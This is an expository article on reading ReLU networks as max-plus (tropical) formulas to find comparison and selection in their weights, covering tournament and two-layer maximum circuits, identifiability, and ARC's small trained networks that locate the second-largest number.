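# Using tropical geometry to find selection and argmax structure in the weights of ReLU networks

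## How a ReLU network becomes a formula of maxima, and what would count as selection

Tropical geometry is a branch of mathematics that studies functions and shapes built from two operations, taking a maximum and adding. It applies to ReLU networks, one of the most common kinds of neural network, because they use little else. A ReLU network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is usually omitted in the output layer.

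Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. They would particularly like to detect when it compares several candidates and chooses the best, because planning depends on this. Rewriting the network as a formula of maxima may expose such comparisons, depending on how the rewriting works and what counts as a choice.

### Arithmetic with maxima

Max-plus algebra, also called tropical algebra, is arithmetic in which "addition" means taking the maximum and "multiplication" means ordinary addition. The tropical sum of 3 and 5 is 5, and their tropical product is 8. French mathematicians coined the name "tropical" in honour of their Brazilian colleague Imre Simon (Maragos, Charisopoulos and Theodosis, 2021, *Tropical Geometry and Machine Learning*). Most familiar laws of arithmetic still hold. For example, multiplication distributes over addition, so 2 + max(3, 5)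 and max(2 + 3, 2 + 5) both equal 7. But no operation undoes a maximum, so you cannot recover the 3 from the result of max(3, 5).

Multiplying x by itself tropically gives x + x, so a tropical power is an ordinary multiple. A tropical monomial is therefore a constant plus multiples of the inputs, such as 1 + 2x. We will call it a "linear term" here.

A tropical polynomial is the maximum of finitely many linear terms. Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks*, use the example

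max(0, 1 + x, 1 + 2x).

The constant 0 is largest when x is below −1, the term 1 + x is largest between −1 and 0, and 1 + 2x is largest above 0. The graph therefore has three straight pieces that get steeper from left to right. Every tropical polynomial is convex, because a maximum of straight lines (or planes) can only bend upward. Each of the three intervals is a linear region, which is a maximal connected region of input space on which the function is a single affine function (a constant plus multiples of the inputs).

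A linear term can also be redundant. In max(0, x, 2x), the term x is never greater than both 0 and 2x, so deleting it doesn't change the function.

The Newton polytope of a tropical polynomial is the convex hull of its slopes, the smallest convex shape containing them. For max(0, 1 + x, 1 + 2x), the slopes are 0, 1 and 2, and the polytope is the segment from 0 to 2. With two inputs, as in max(x, 2 + y, 7) from Maragos and colleagues, the slopes are the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the polytope is a triangle. The polytope alone does not determine which terms have their own linear region, since max(0, x, 2x) has the same polytope as the first example but two linear regions instead of three. The difference appears when each slope is plotted together with its constant. For max(0, 1 + x, 1 + 2x), this gives the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the middle point lies above the line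 joining the other two. For max(0, x, 2x), it gives (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the middle point lies on the line joining the other two. Each corner on the upper side of the convex hull of these plotted points corresponds to a linear region.

Tropical polynomials are convex, but networks can also compute functions that are not. For example, min(x, y), the smaller of two numbers, bends downward, so no tropical polynomial equals it. It can be written as a difference of two tropical polynomials, min(x, y) = (x + y) − max(x, y), which for 3 and 5 gives 8 − 5 = 3. Such a difference is called a tropical rational function. It is the max-plus counterpart of a fraction, because subtraction undoes tropical multiplication.

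### Why every ReLU network is a difference of two maxima

Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) proved in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with integer weights and real biases compute exactly the tropical rational functions. Requiring integer weights loses little generality, because fractions can approximate real weights arbitrarily closely, and multiplying through by a common denominator turns those fractions into integers. Lezeau and colleagues remove the restriction by allowing linear terms with any real slope, as do the examples below.

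The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose every unit in some layer has an output of the form F − G, where F and G are each a maximum of linear terms. This is trivially true at the input, where x = x − 0. Now take a unit in the next layer. Adding two maxima gives another maximum, over all pairs of terms:

max(a, b) + max(c, d) = max(a + c, a + d, b + c, b + d).

Multiplying a maximum by a positive number is harmless as well. Multiplying by a negative number is not, because it turns a maximum into a minimum. The remedy is to keep two piles. An incoming F − G with positive weight w adds wF to the pile P and wG to the pile N. With negative weight −w it adds wG to P and wF to N. The bias goes into P. No maximum ever meets a negative number, so P and N are both maxima of linear terms, and the weighted sum is P − N. Applying ReLU gives

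max(0, P − N) = max(N, P) − N,

which is again a difference of two maxima. Repeating the step for each layer covers the whole network, and an output unit without a ReLU simply stops at P − N.

Zhang and colleagues also proved the converse: any difference of two tropical polynomials is the output of some ReLU network. Five layers suffice if each polynomial has at most eight linear terms, and the number of layers that suffices grows with the logarithm of the number of terms. They credit Raman Arora and co-workers with a similar earlier theorem, which shows that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many affine pieces.

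Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small network with two inputs, six ReLU units and no biases. The first layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). In the second layer, one unit computes ReLU(ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x)) and the other two repeat ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). The output is the first of these second-layer values, minus ReLU(y), plus ReLU(−y), which simplifies to max(−y, min(0, −x)).

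Following the two-pile recipe mechanically produces a maximum of seven distinct linear terms minus a maximum of six. A little algebra finds a much shorter formula for the same function:

max(0, −y, x − y) − max(0, x).

Both are correct, and there are infinitely many others, because adding the same convex function to both halves doesn't change the difference. A convex split is any way of writing an output as one convex function minus another.

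The activation pattern of an input records which ReLU units are on and which are off. At x = 1, y = 2, the six units of this network are on, on, off in the first layer and on, on, off in the second, which gives the pattern 110110. Every input with x > 0 and y > x has that pattern, and the network computes −x for all of them. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero, so the network computes an affine function.

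Activation patterns and linear regions do not match one to one. This network has three linear regions, on which it computes 0, −x and −y, but seven activation patterns. Two of the seven occur only where y is exactly 0, and three of the others lie inside the region for −y. That region is a wedge wider than a half-plane, so it is not convex, whereas the regions of a single tropical polynomial always are. Stargalla and colleagues found six inequivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, which give counts ranging from three to seven for this network.

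### One unit as a comparator

The last step of the proof contains an identity worth having on its own. For any two quantities a and b,

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

With a = 7 and b = 4, both sides are 3. With a = 2 and b = 4, both are 0. A unit whose input is a − b therefore outputs the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero if it does not. Adding b to that output gives the larger of the two. A unit or small group of units that does this is a comparator. In the six-unit network, the first unit of the second layer is a comparator with a = y and b = ReLU(x). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, applied the identity to trained weights in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of very small networks published as test cases for interpretability. There, ARC used it to write the behaviour of individual neurons as readable expressions.

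Zhang and colleagues use the same device to build a maximum out of ReLU units:

max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q).

Only the first of these three units compares p with q. The other two rebuild q, which takes two units because q may be negative and a single ReLU sets negative values to zero.

The identity applies to every ReLU unit, because a unit's input is always the difference between its positively weighted part and its negatively weighted part. Every unit therefore compares two quantities, a and b, and we can choose them in endless ways. Even ReLU(x) compares x with zero. So calling a unit a "comparator" is informative only when a and b mean something in the task, such as the values of two moves in a game.

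### Max and argmax

The maximum of a set of scores is the highest score, and the argmax identifies the candidate that has it. For the scores 2.00 and 2.01, the maximum is 2.01 and the argmax is the second candidate. If the first score rises to 2.02, the maximum increases by only 0.01, but the argmax switches to the first candidate. Written as a list with a 1 for the winner and 0 elsewhere, the argmax jumps from (0, 1) to (1, 0). *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this makes training difficult because the map from scores to the winner is discontinuous and is flat almost everywhere else, so small changes in the scores give a learning algorithm no signal to follow.

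A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can represent a maximum exactly but an argmax only approximately. One approximation is a steep ramp. The expression

ReLU(100(a − b)) − ReLU(100(a − b) − 1)

is 0 when a does not exceed b and 1 when a leads by at least 0.01. In between it takes intermediate values; with a lead of 0.005 the network "half chooses" a. Larger weights narrow the zone of indecision without removing it. The same limitation applies when a network has to pass on something attached to the winner, such as the move that earned the best score, because two nearly equal scores may belong to very different moves.

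Another approximation is softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total so that they add up to 1. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls it "softargmax", which is more accurate because it softens the choice of a winner rather than the winning value. The approximation is better when the winner's lead is larger. A lemma that *Learning through Internalization* (2026) takes from earlier work bounds the total error by 2T·e^(−γ) for T candidates when the best leads every other by at least γ. For ten candidates and a lead of 10, the error is below 0.001. With a lead of 1, the bound exceeds 7, which is uninformative because the total error can never be more than 2.

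The remaining option is to leave the argmax out of the network, as ARC's networks for locating the second-largest number in a list do. Each network outputs one score per position, and a separate final step picks the position with the highest score. Anyone looking for a discrete choice in the weights may therefore find only the computation of the scores, because ordinary code makes the choice afterwards.

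### The copying problem

Consider a network that returns its input unchanged. A single ReLU would destroy negative numbers, so the usual construction takes two:

x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

For x = −3 this is 0 − 3. The formula is a tropical rational function with two maxima, each over two linear terms, but it performs no selection. The six-unit network above uses four of its six units to copy y in this way. Every ReLU unit contributes a maximum, so finding maxima in a network is not evidence of selection.

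Counting only the bends that remain in the function as a whole excludes copying, but still includes functions that serve other purposes. In the copying formula, each half bends at zero, and the two bends cancel to leave a straight line. The absolute value, max(x, −x), has a bend that doesn't cancel, but it measures a distance from zero. A network fitted to a day's temperatures bends wherever the curve does. By the converse half of the theorem, any continuous function with finitely many affine pieces has a formula of maxima, whatever its purpose. Every ReLU network can be rewritten exactly in this form, so the existence of such a formula is not evidence that a network selects. Any evidence has to come from what the linear terms stand for and how the weights produce them.

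### Selection and search

The standard definition of search inside a network comes from AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". It coins the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that fits this description. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no optimization algorithm, and the search was done by its human designer. In their view, image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, although training optimizes them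 for accuracy.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, pointed out that this definition covers only one of two things people call optimization. In what he calls selection, a process can produce any of a range of options, gets a score for each, and outputs one. The simplest case is a filter that accepts or rejects options in a single pass. In control, a process follows one path and corrects it along the way, as a heat-seeking missile does. A chess program does both, since it selects among many imagined moves to play its one actual game.

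Here, selection means computing a score for each of several candidates and passing on the best candidate or its score. A network that returns the largest of ten inputs performs selection, with each input serving as its own score. A search-like circuit also produces the candidate actions or plans before scoring them and selecting among them, often repeatedly. Selection is thus one component of search, and finding it is a more modest result than finding search.

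These definitions are workable but do not settle every case. A reader commenting on the post *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) argued that language models already search, because they score every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then output the most probable. The post's author replied that a network can produce a single probability distribution without search. Given the distinction between max and argmax, the disagreement is mostly about where selection happens. The final readout plainly involves selection, and the open question is whether the weights that produce the scores do too. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* considers the 2019 definition very hard to apply to the weights of most networks, but the definition is still used. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (2026), a conference talk about a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban,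 presents that network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

*Searching for Searching for Search* tries to define search broadly enough to cover every kind and concludes that the resulting definition is useless for detection. It recommends looking for smaller steps with tighter definitions, such as evaluating, comparing and selecting. A tropical method has its best chance with these smaller steps, because one of them, comparison, is the only step that max-plus algebra can express exactly. To be useful, the method would have to meet five requirements.

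1. It reads the weights. If search is a matter of internal structure, a formula fitted to inputs and outputs cannot establish it, since a lookup table might produce the same answers.

2. It names the candidates and the comparison. "This unit computes max(a, b) − b" is true of every unit for some a and b. A useful finding identifies a and b as, say, the scores of two routes through a maze, and shows where the result goes next. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, warn that the candidates need not be complete solutions. A chess network might compare threats to be met, in which case a method that looks only for moves would miss them.

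3. It stays silent on networks that select nothing. The copying network is the minimum control, and networks fitted to smooth curves or random data make harder ones. Without such controls a method that reports selection everywhere will look like a success.

4. Its finding survives causal intervention, meaning that changing an internal activation or weight has the effect the explanation predicts. If a unit really compares a with b, then raising a by 1 when a is already ahead should raise its output by 1, and whatever depends on the choice should change when the order of a and b changes. NicholasKees and janus give the reason for insisting on this. A probe, a small model trained to read some concept off a network's activations, may appear to find "king safety" in a chess network when it has picked up the number of pieces on the board. They add that interventions have troubles of their own,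 because it is hard to alter one concept inside a network without disturbing others tied to it.

5. Its cost stays manageable as networks grow. ARC fully explained a network with ten parameters by checking its linear regions almost one at a time, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and ARC would not count the same procedure as an explanation of a much deeper network.

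## Building the maximum of n numbers by hand: one function, many weight layouts

The simplest network that performs selection returns the largest of n numbers. We can write its weights by hand, so we know exactly how it works. This makes it a good test of whether networks that compute the same function have the same recognizable weight layout.

### The tournament

The smallest case is the three-unit network described earlier, max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q).

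To find the maximum of four numbers a, b, c and d, one copy of this network can compare a and b while another compares c and d. A third copy then compares the two results. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, takes this tournament as the standard construction. Each round halves the number of candidates, so n numbers need log₂(n) rounds, rounded up, and each round takes one hidden layer (a layer of ReLU units). Each comparison uses three units and eliminates one number, so when n is a power of two, the full network has 3(n − 1) hidden units.

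With the inputs (3, 1, 4, 2), the first hidden layer plays two matches:

ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, ReLU(1) = 1, ReLU(−1) = 0, which combine to 2 + 1 − 0 = 3;

ReLU(4 − 2) = 2, ReLU(2) = 2, ReLU(−2) = 0, which combine to 2 + 2 − 0 = 4.

The second hidden layer plays the final:

ReLU(3 − 4) = 0, ReLU(4) = 4, ReLU(−4) = 0, which combine to 0 + 4 − 0 = 4.

Only a combination of three first-layer units represents the winner of a first-round match. The comparison unit in the second layer computes 3 − 4 from all six first-layer outputs, using the weights 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1.

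If the bracket instead pairs a with c and b with d, the first-layer outputs change from (2, 1, 0, 2, 2, 0) to (0, 4, 0, 0, 2, 0), and the final round compares 4 with 2. The answer is still 4, and both brackets give the same maximum for any inputs. But their weights differ. The unit that compared a with b had input weights (1, −1, 0, 0), and its replacement has (1, 0, −1, 0).

Four numbers can be arranged in three brackets. Each bracket has three matches, and each match can rebuild either number, since q + ReLU(p − q) and p + ReLU(q − p) both equal max(p, q). That gives 3 × 2³ = 24 weight layouts for the same function, all with six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. Eight numbers give 40,320 layouts.

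### How many layers a maximum needs

All these layouts are tournaments. For several years, it was an open question whether a network needs a tournament to compute an exact maximum. The answer matters for other functions too, because Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous function of d inputs with finitely many affine pieces is a sum of maxima of d + 1 affine functions, some with minus signs. A network can compute those maxima side by side and combine them in its output layer, so any depth that suffices for the maximum of d + 1 numbers suffices for every function that a ReLU network with d inputs can compute.

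One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers but not of three. Each hidden unit bends the function by the same amount along an entire hyperplane, so a sum of units cannot produce a bend that covers only part of one. The maximum of three numbers needs such a bend, because it bends at x₁ = x₂ only where x₃ is smaller than both.

A tournament does not always use the fewest hidden layers possible. Bakaev, Brunck, Hertrich, Stade and Yehudayoff (2026) built a network that finds the largest of five numbers with two hidden layers, while a tournament needs three. This disproved a 2021 conjecture by Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella that the tournament's depth is the best possible, and five numbers is the smallest case in which the conjecture could fail. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved that the conjecture holds for networks with integer weights.

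Their method uses Newton polytopes. The slopes of max(x₁, …, xₙ) are n points that span a simplex, which is a segment for two numbers, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Adding two functions corresponds to adding their polytopes point by point, and taking their maximum corresponds to taking the convex hull of both polytopes. One hidden layer can therefore make sums of segments, such as parallelograms, and a second layer can take the convex hull of two such sums. Two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum if adding and subtracting these pieces can produce the simplex. Bakaev and co-workers found a way to cut up the simplex for five numbers that makes this possible.

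In July 2026, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues extended this to twelve numbers by computer in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*. They fixed one type of building block, the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima, and looked for a weighted combination of such blocks equal to the maximum. Because the maximum ignores the order of its inputs, they could average every block over all orderings and check the result only on sorted inputs, where each pairwise maximum is the later of the two numbers. This gives a system of linear equations in which every bend must cancel and the linear part must equal the last number. For six numbers, a solution with four nonzero coefficients exists. For twelve, the search began with more than 12 million candidate blocks and found a solution with 16,536 nonzero coefficients. The computation for thirteen numbers exceeded the available computing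 resources.

Nesting the same construction gives the maximum of any n numbers with at most ⌈log₆(n/2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers. Two, three and four hidden layers are then enough for 12, 72 and 432 numbers, compared with 4, 8 and 16 for a tournament.

Wang and Basu (2026) independently ran a similar search and in August published coefficients for five to eight numbers in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*. Their coefficients differ from those of Rueß and colleagues. Both use the same type of block and the same depth, but for five numbers Wang and Basu combine seven averaged blocks and Rueß and colleagues combine three. Wang and Basu note that the representation is not unique.

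Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues settled the question in October 2026 with *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, which proved that two hidden layers suffice for every n, and hence for every function that any ReLU network computes. One of their two proofs enlarges the simplex n times and slices it according to the signs of the coordinates. This leaves only copies of the original simplex and some leftovers of lower dimension. The slices can be rewritten as a signed sum of pyramids with parallelepiped bases, which two hidden layers can produce. The leftovers involve maxima of fewer numbers, which the same argument has already covered. AI models did a good deal of this work. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the concrete constructions behind two central lemmas of this proof, then wrote a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

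The theorem for integer weights still holds, because the shallow networks need fractional weights. Multiplying the weights by a common denominator makes them integers, but the network then computes a multiple of the maximum.

### Six numbers around a hexagon

The computer-generated formulas are too large to show how a shallow network gets the right answer. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a formula for the maximum of six numbers that is small enough to follow. A computer search found the formula, but its proof can be checked by hand.

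Place the numbers x₀ to x₅ at the corners of a hexagon. Let μᵢ be the larger of the two numbers at the ends of the edge from corner i to corner i + 1, counting around so that corner 0 follows corner 5. Let δᵥ be the larger of the two neighbours of corner v. These are twelve of the fifteen pairwise maxima; the three pairs of opposite corners play no part. The identity is

12 · max(x₀, …, x₅) = 2(μ₀ + μ₁ + … + μ₅) + (a signed sum of 39 absolute values).

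Each absolute value contains a small combination of pairwise maxima whose coefficients sum to zero. Six of these combinations are doubled differences between edges, such as 2(μ₀ − μ₂), nine compare two pairs of edges, and 24 involve a δ. Twenty-one of the absolute values are added and 18 are subtracted.

Take the numbers (9, 2, 5, 1, 7, 3). The edge maxima are 9, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 9, which add up to 42 and contribute twice that, 84. Twelve times the maximum is 108, so the absolute values must contribute the remaining 24. The six doubled differences contribute 32 and the other 33 terms add up to −8, which gives 24.

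The cancellation is local. For each corner v, four terms contain δᵥ, two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. One of the plus terms is |δᵥ − μᵥ − μᵥ₊₁ + μᵥ₊₃|. Its minus partner is identical except that μᵥ₋₁, the other edge at corner v, replaces μᵥ. If the number at v is larger than both its neighbours, it is the maximum on both edges at v, so the partners are equal and cancel. This happens at the corners holding 9, 5 and 7 in the example. If one of the neighbours is larger instead, δᵥ equals the maximum on one of the two edges, and the four terms reduce to expressions in the edge maxima alone. Myrisiotis rotates the hexagon so that the largest number is at corner 0, goes through these cases, and shows that the remaining terms either cancel or add up to the required amount.

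Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), the identity directly gives a network with two hidden layers. After some simplification, the layers have 17 and 41 units, and every weight is a multiple of 1/6.

### The width needed at each depth

A tournament for six numbers has three hidden layers but only 17 hidden units, while the hexagon network has two hidden layers and 58 units. Other two-layer constructions are far wider. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) simplified the general proof into an explicit network for any n, called the Caterpillar Net. The width of its first hidden layer grows roughly as n², but the width of its second grows faster than exponentially, as 2 raised to a multiple of n·log n. The known options for six numbers compare as follows:

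| Layout for six numbers | Hidden layers | Units in each hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 3 | 9, 5, 3 |
| Hexagon network (Myrisiotis) | 2 | 17, 41 |
| Averaged blocks (Rueß and colleagues) | 2 | at most 27, at most 8,640 |
| Caterpillar Net (Zimmermann) | 2 | 22, 315,872 |

In January 2026 Safran proved that computing an exact maximum requires a minimum width at each depth. For large enough n, a network with two hidden layers needs at least about 0.1·n² units in its widest layer. With three hidden layers the exponent falls from 2 to 4/3, and with four to 8/7. For 65,536 numbers, the widest layer must have at least 429 million units with two hidden layers and at least 264,000 with three. A tournament needs 16 hidden layers, but its widest has only 98,304 units.

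The proof works by removing one layer at a time. The maximum has a bend for every pair of inputs, and a narrow first layer cannot produce them all. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then guarantees a sizeable group of inputs for which the first layer produces none of the pairwise bends. Setting all the other inputs to very negative numbers locks every first-layer unit on or off, so the first layer becomes linear and can be merged into the next. The resulting network has one fewer layer and still computes the maximum of the group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a network that computes the maximum of three numbers with a single hidden layer, which is impossible.

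This quadratic minimum is far below the second-layer widths in the general constructions, and nobody yet knows how narrow a two-layer network that computes the maximum can be. The bounds also apply only to exact computation. A trained network is nearly always slightly wrong, and a single hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. So the width theorem does not imply that a trained network must learn a tournament, although a tournament needs fewer neurons to compute the maximum exactly.

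### What a search for tournaments would miss

A detection method might look for tournament-shaped weights, where some units subtract one input from another and later units subtract one winner from another. It would find all 24 layouts for four numbers if it allowed for every bracket. It would also match most of the hexagon network's first layer, because 15 of the 17 units compute ReLU(xₐ − x_b) for some pair of inputs. But each number takes part in four overlapping pairs, so these comparisons do not eliminate any numbers as a tournament round would.

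The second layer is further from the template. One of its units computes

ReLU(max(x₀, x₂) + max(x₄, x₅) − max(x₁, x₂) − max(x₂, x₃)).

This unit is formally a comparator, but the two quantities it compares are sums of pairwise maxima, not scores of candidates. The pairs overlap, with x₂ in three of the four. A method that required comparators to have meaningful inputs would reject this unit, and therefore the network, even though the network computes the maximum exactly.

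Deleting a unit from each network shows the same difference. In the tournament on (3, 1, 4, 2), deleting the unit that compares c with d makes the network pass on 2 instead of 4 from that pair, so it returns 3, the largest of the remaining inputs. In the hexagon network on (9, 2, 5, 1, 7, 3), the unit displayed above outputs 6 and has an output weight of 1/6. Deleting it changes the answer from 9 to 8, which is not one of the inputs. So the tournament has parts that each decide one comparison, while the hexagon network computes the maximum as a sum in which no part does this.

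In tropical algebra, every exact layout simplifies to the same formula, max(x₁, …, xₙ), which has n linear terms and a simplex as its Newton polytope. A method that could reach this formula would recognize the maximum in any layout, but it would discard the differences between layouts, which are needed to explain how a particular network works. The hexagon network still performs selection, because it passes on the best score, but none of its intermediate steps look like choosing.

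### How far a function fixes its weights

For some networks, unlike the examples so far, the function almost completely determines the weights. A ReLU network's function never changes when we reorder the units within a layer, or when we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Weights are identifiable if, with the layer sizes fixed, these are the only changes that preserve the function.

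*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, May 2026) proves that identifiable weights exist for every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. Around some identifiable settings, every sufficiently small change of the weights gives another identifiable setting. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not to weight settings. One consequence is that the number of independent directions in which such a network's function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The architecture of the four-number tournament has 55 parameters, counting biases, and nine hidden units, so its functions can vary in 46 independent directions.

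Grillo and Montúfar also constructed an open set of weights for which no smaller version of the network computes the same function. These weights are still not identifiable, meaning that the function does not determine them.

Their analysis assumes the weights are "generic", meaning they meet two conditions. First, within each region into which the earlier layers divide input space, the boundaries where the next layer's units switch must be in general position and avoid the region's corners. Second, every product of successive weight matrices must have the highest possible rank, whichever units are switched off. Almost all weight settings meet both conditions, but the tournament meets neither. It fails the first because its copying units ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b) switch at the same boundary and because, without biases, all its boundaries run through the origin. It fails the second because the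 copying units in its second layer have opposite input weights, which lowers the rank of that layer's matrix from three to two. The hexagon network also has no biases and contains a copying pair, so it isn't generic either.

Weights that fail these conditions may still be identifiable, but the 24 tournament layouts show that a tournament's weights are not. The layouts share an architecture and compute the same function, yet no reordering or rescaling of units turns one into another. The same reasoning applies to any exact maximum circuit. Since the maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, swapping two inputs always gives another set of weights for the same function. The original weights can be identifiable only if every such swap amounts to reordering and rescaling the units, so the circuit has to treat all its inputs alike. A tournament doesn't, because each number is compared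 with only one other in the first round. The hexagon network doesn't either, because it never directly compares numbers at opposite corners.

The two-layer maximum circuits cannot have generic weights, because they depend on bends cancelling exactly. In a generic network, a boundary where a unit switches always leaves a visible bend in the output, unless some entire layer is off there. Grillo and Montúfar proved that for most architectures, there is an open set of weights whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide. By the October theorem, a network with two hidden layers can still compute those functions, but only with specially tuned weights.

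Training rarely produces exact coincidences between weights, so a trained network is likely to be generic. This is of limited use, because identifiability concerns functions that agree exactly on every input. Adding a little noise to the weights of each of the 24 tournaments gives 24 networks whose outputs are almost the same over any bounded range of inputs but whose weights are as different as before. Even if each noisy network's exact function determined its weights, measuring its outputs to within a small error would not reveal which bracket it uses.

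## Trained networks that locate the second-largest number

The previous section covered weights constructed by hand or by a program to compute a maximum exactly. A trained network's weights come from gradient descent and need not have such a clean structure. The most direct test of whether a max-plus reading still works on trained weights is AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks that ARC released in January 2026. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, grouped into four families that each perform a different simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are ReLU networks and their task involves little except comparing numbers, so a method that cannot find selection in them is unlikely to find it in larger networks.

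### The architecture

A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. In these networks the state h is a list of d numbers, one per neuron, and it starts at zero. When the next input x arrives, the network replaces h with

ReLU(W·h + u·x).

Here W is a d × d matrix of weights between neurons, and u holds one input weight per neuron. After the last of the n inputs, the network computes n scores, V·h, where V is an n × d matrix. Its output is the position with the highest score. The networks have no biases, so they have d² + d + nd parameters.

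ARC analysed three of them, and built a better version of each by hand:

| Length of list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

The accuracies are for lists of random numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). Each network uses the same W and u at every step, so the largest one, when unrolled, is a ten-layer ReLU network with 160 units and shared weights across layers.

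### What ARC counts as an explanation

Under ARC's unusually strict standard for understanding a network, an explanation must yield a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. Running the network on thousands of random lists also gives an estimate, but only by assuming that the untried lists resemble the tried ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function of n bits whose average output should be zero, according to a simple argument. If someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, the sampling estimate of the average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because it still treats the untried inputs as averaging zero until someone finds the structure that makes the output 1.

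One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. A stricter test is surprise accounting, which ARC set out in an earlier post, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures, in bits, how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Checking the sign of a weight adds one bit, because the sign could have been positive or negative. Finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. Any accuracy that the explanation fails to predict adds more. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights.

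### Two numbers: checking every region

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC's hand-built network for this case is always right. Call its neurons f and g. When an input x arrives, their new values are

f ← ReLU(−f + g + x),

g ← ReLU(f − g − x),

and at the end the first position scores f − g and the second scores g − f.

On the list (2, 5), the first input gives f = ReLU(2) = 2 and g = ReLU(−2) = 0. The second gives f = ReLU(−2 + 0 + 5) = 3 and g = ReLU(2 − 0 − 5) = 0. The scores are 3 and −3, so the answer is the first position, which holds the 2. On (5, 2), the first input gives f = 5 and g = 0, and the second gives f = ReLU(−5 + 0 + 2) = 0 and g = ReLU(5 − 0 − 2) = 3. The scores are −3 and 3, so the answer is the second position, which holds the 2.

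The two-number network's scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, which a network without ReLUs could compute. Its two neurons look like perfect comparators, since they end up as ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), but subtracting one from the other gives the linear function x₁ − x₀. This is the copying problem again, and all of the selection happens when the final step picks the higher score. The network is therefore a poor test for finding selection in weights, though a good one for ARC's method of proof.

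Training arrived at nearly the same arrangement. Rescaling the neurons turns the trained network into

f ← ReLU(−p·f + q·g + x),

g ← ReLU(r·f − s·g − x),

where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. The second score minus the first is βg − αf for some positive α and β. From these facts ARC derived the layout of the linear regions, which are six wedges meeting at the origin of the (x₀, x₁) plane. When x₀ is positive, the first input gives f = x₀ and g = 0. The second then gives f = ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and g = ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁), which accounts for three of the wedges:

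- Where x₁ is below p·x₀, only g is on. The score difference is β(r·x₀ − x₁), which is positive, so the network correctly picks the second position.
- Where x₁ is above r·x₀, only f is on. The difference is −α(x₁ − p·x₀), which is negative, so the network correctly picks the first.
- Between the two, both neurons are on, and the difference is (αp + βr)x₀ − (α + β)x₁.

The network answers correctly in the two outer wedges whatever its exact weights are. The middle wedge contains the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, and the network is correct throughout this wedge only if αp + βr = α + β. Negative values of x₀ give three more wedges with the same pattern.

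In the trained network, the two coefficients in each middle wedge agree to within about one part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer therefore has a slope that differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, which tilts the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. Together, the two middle wedges give wrong answers over about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, or one list in about 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. Estimating the error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists to reach the same precision.

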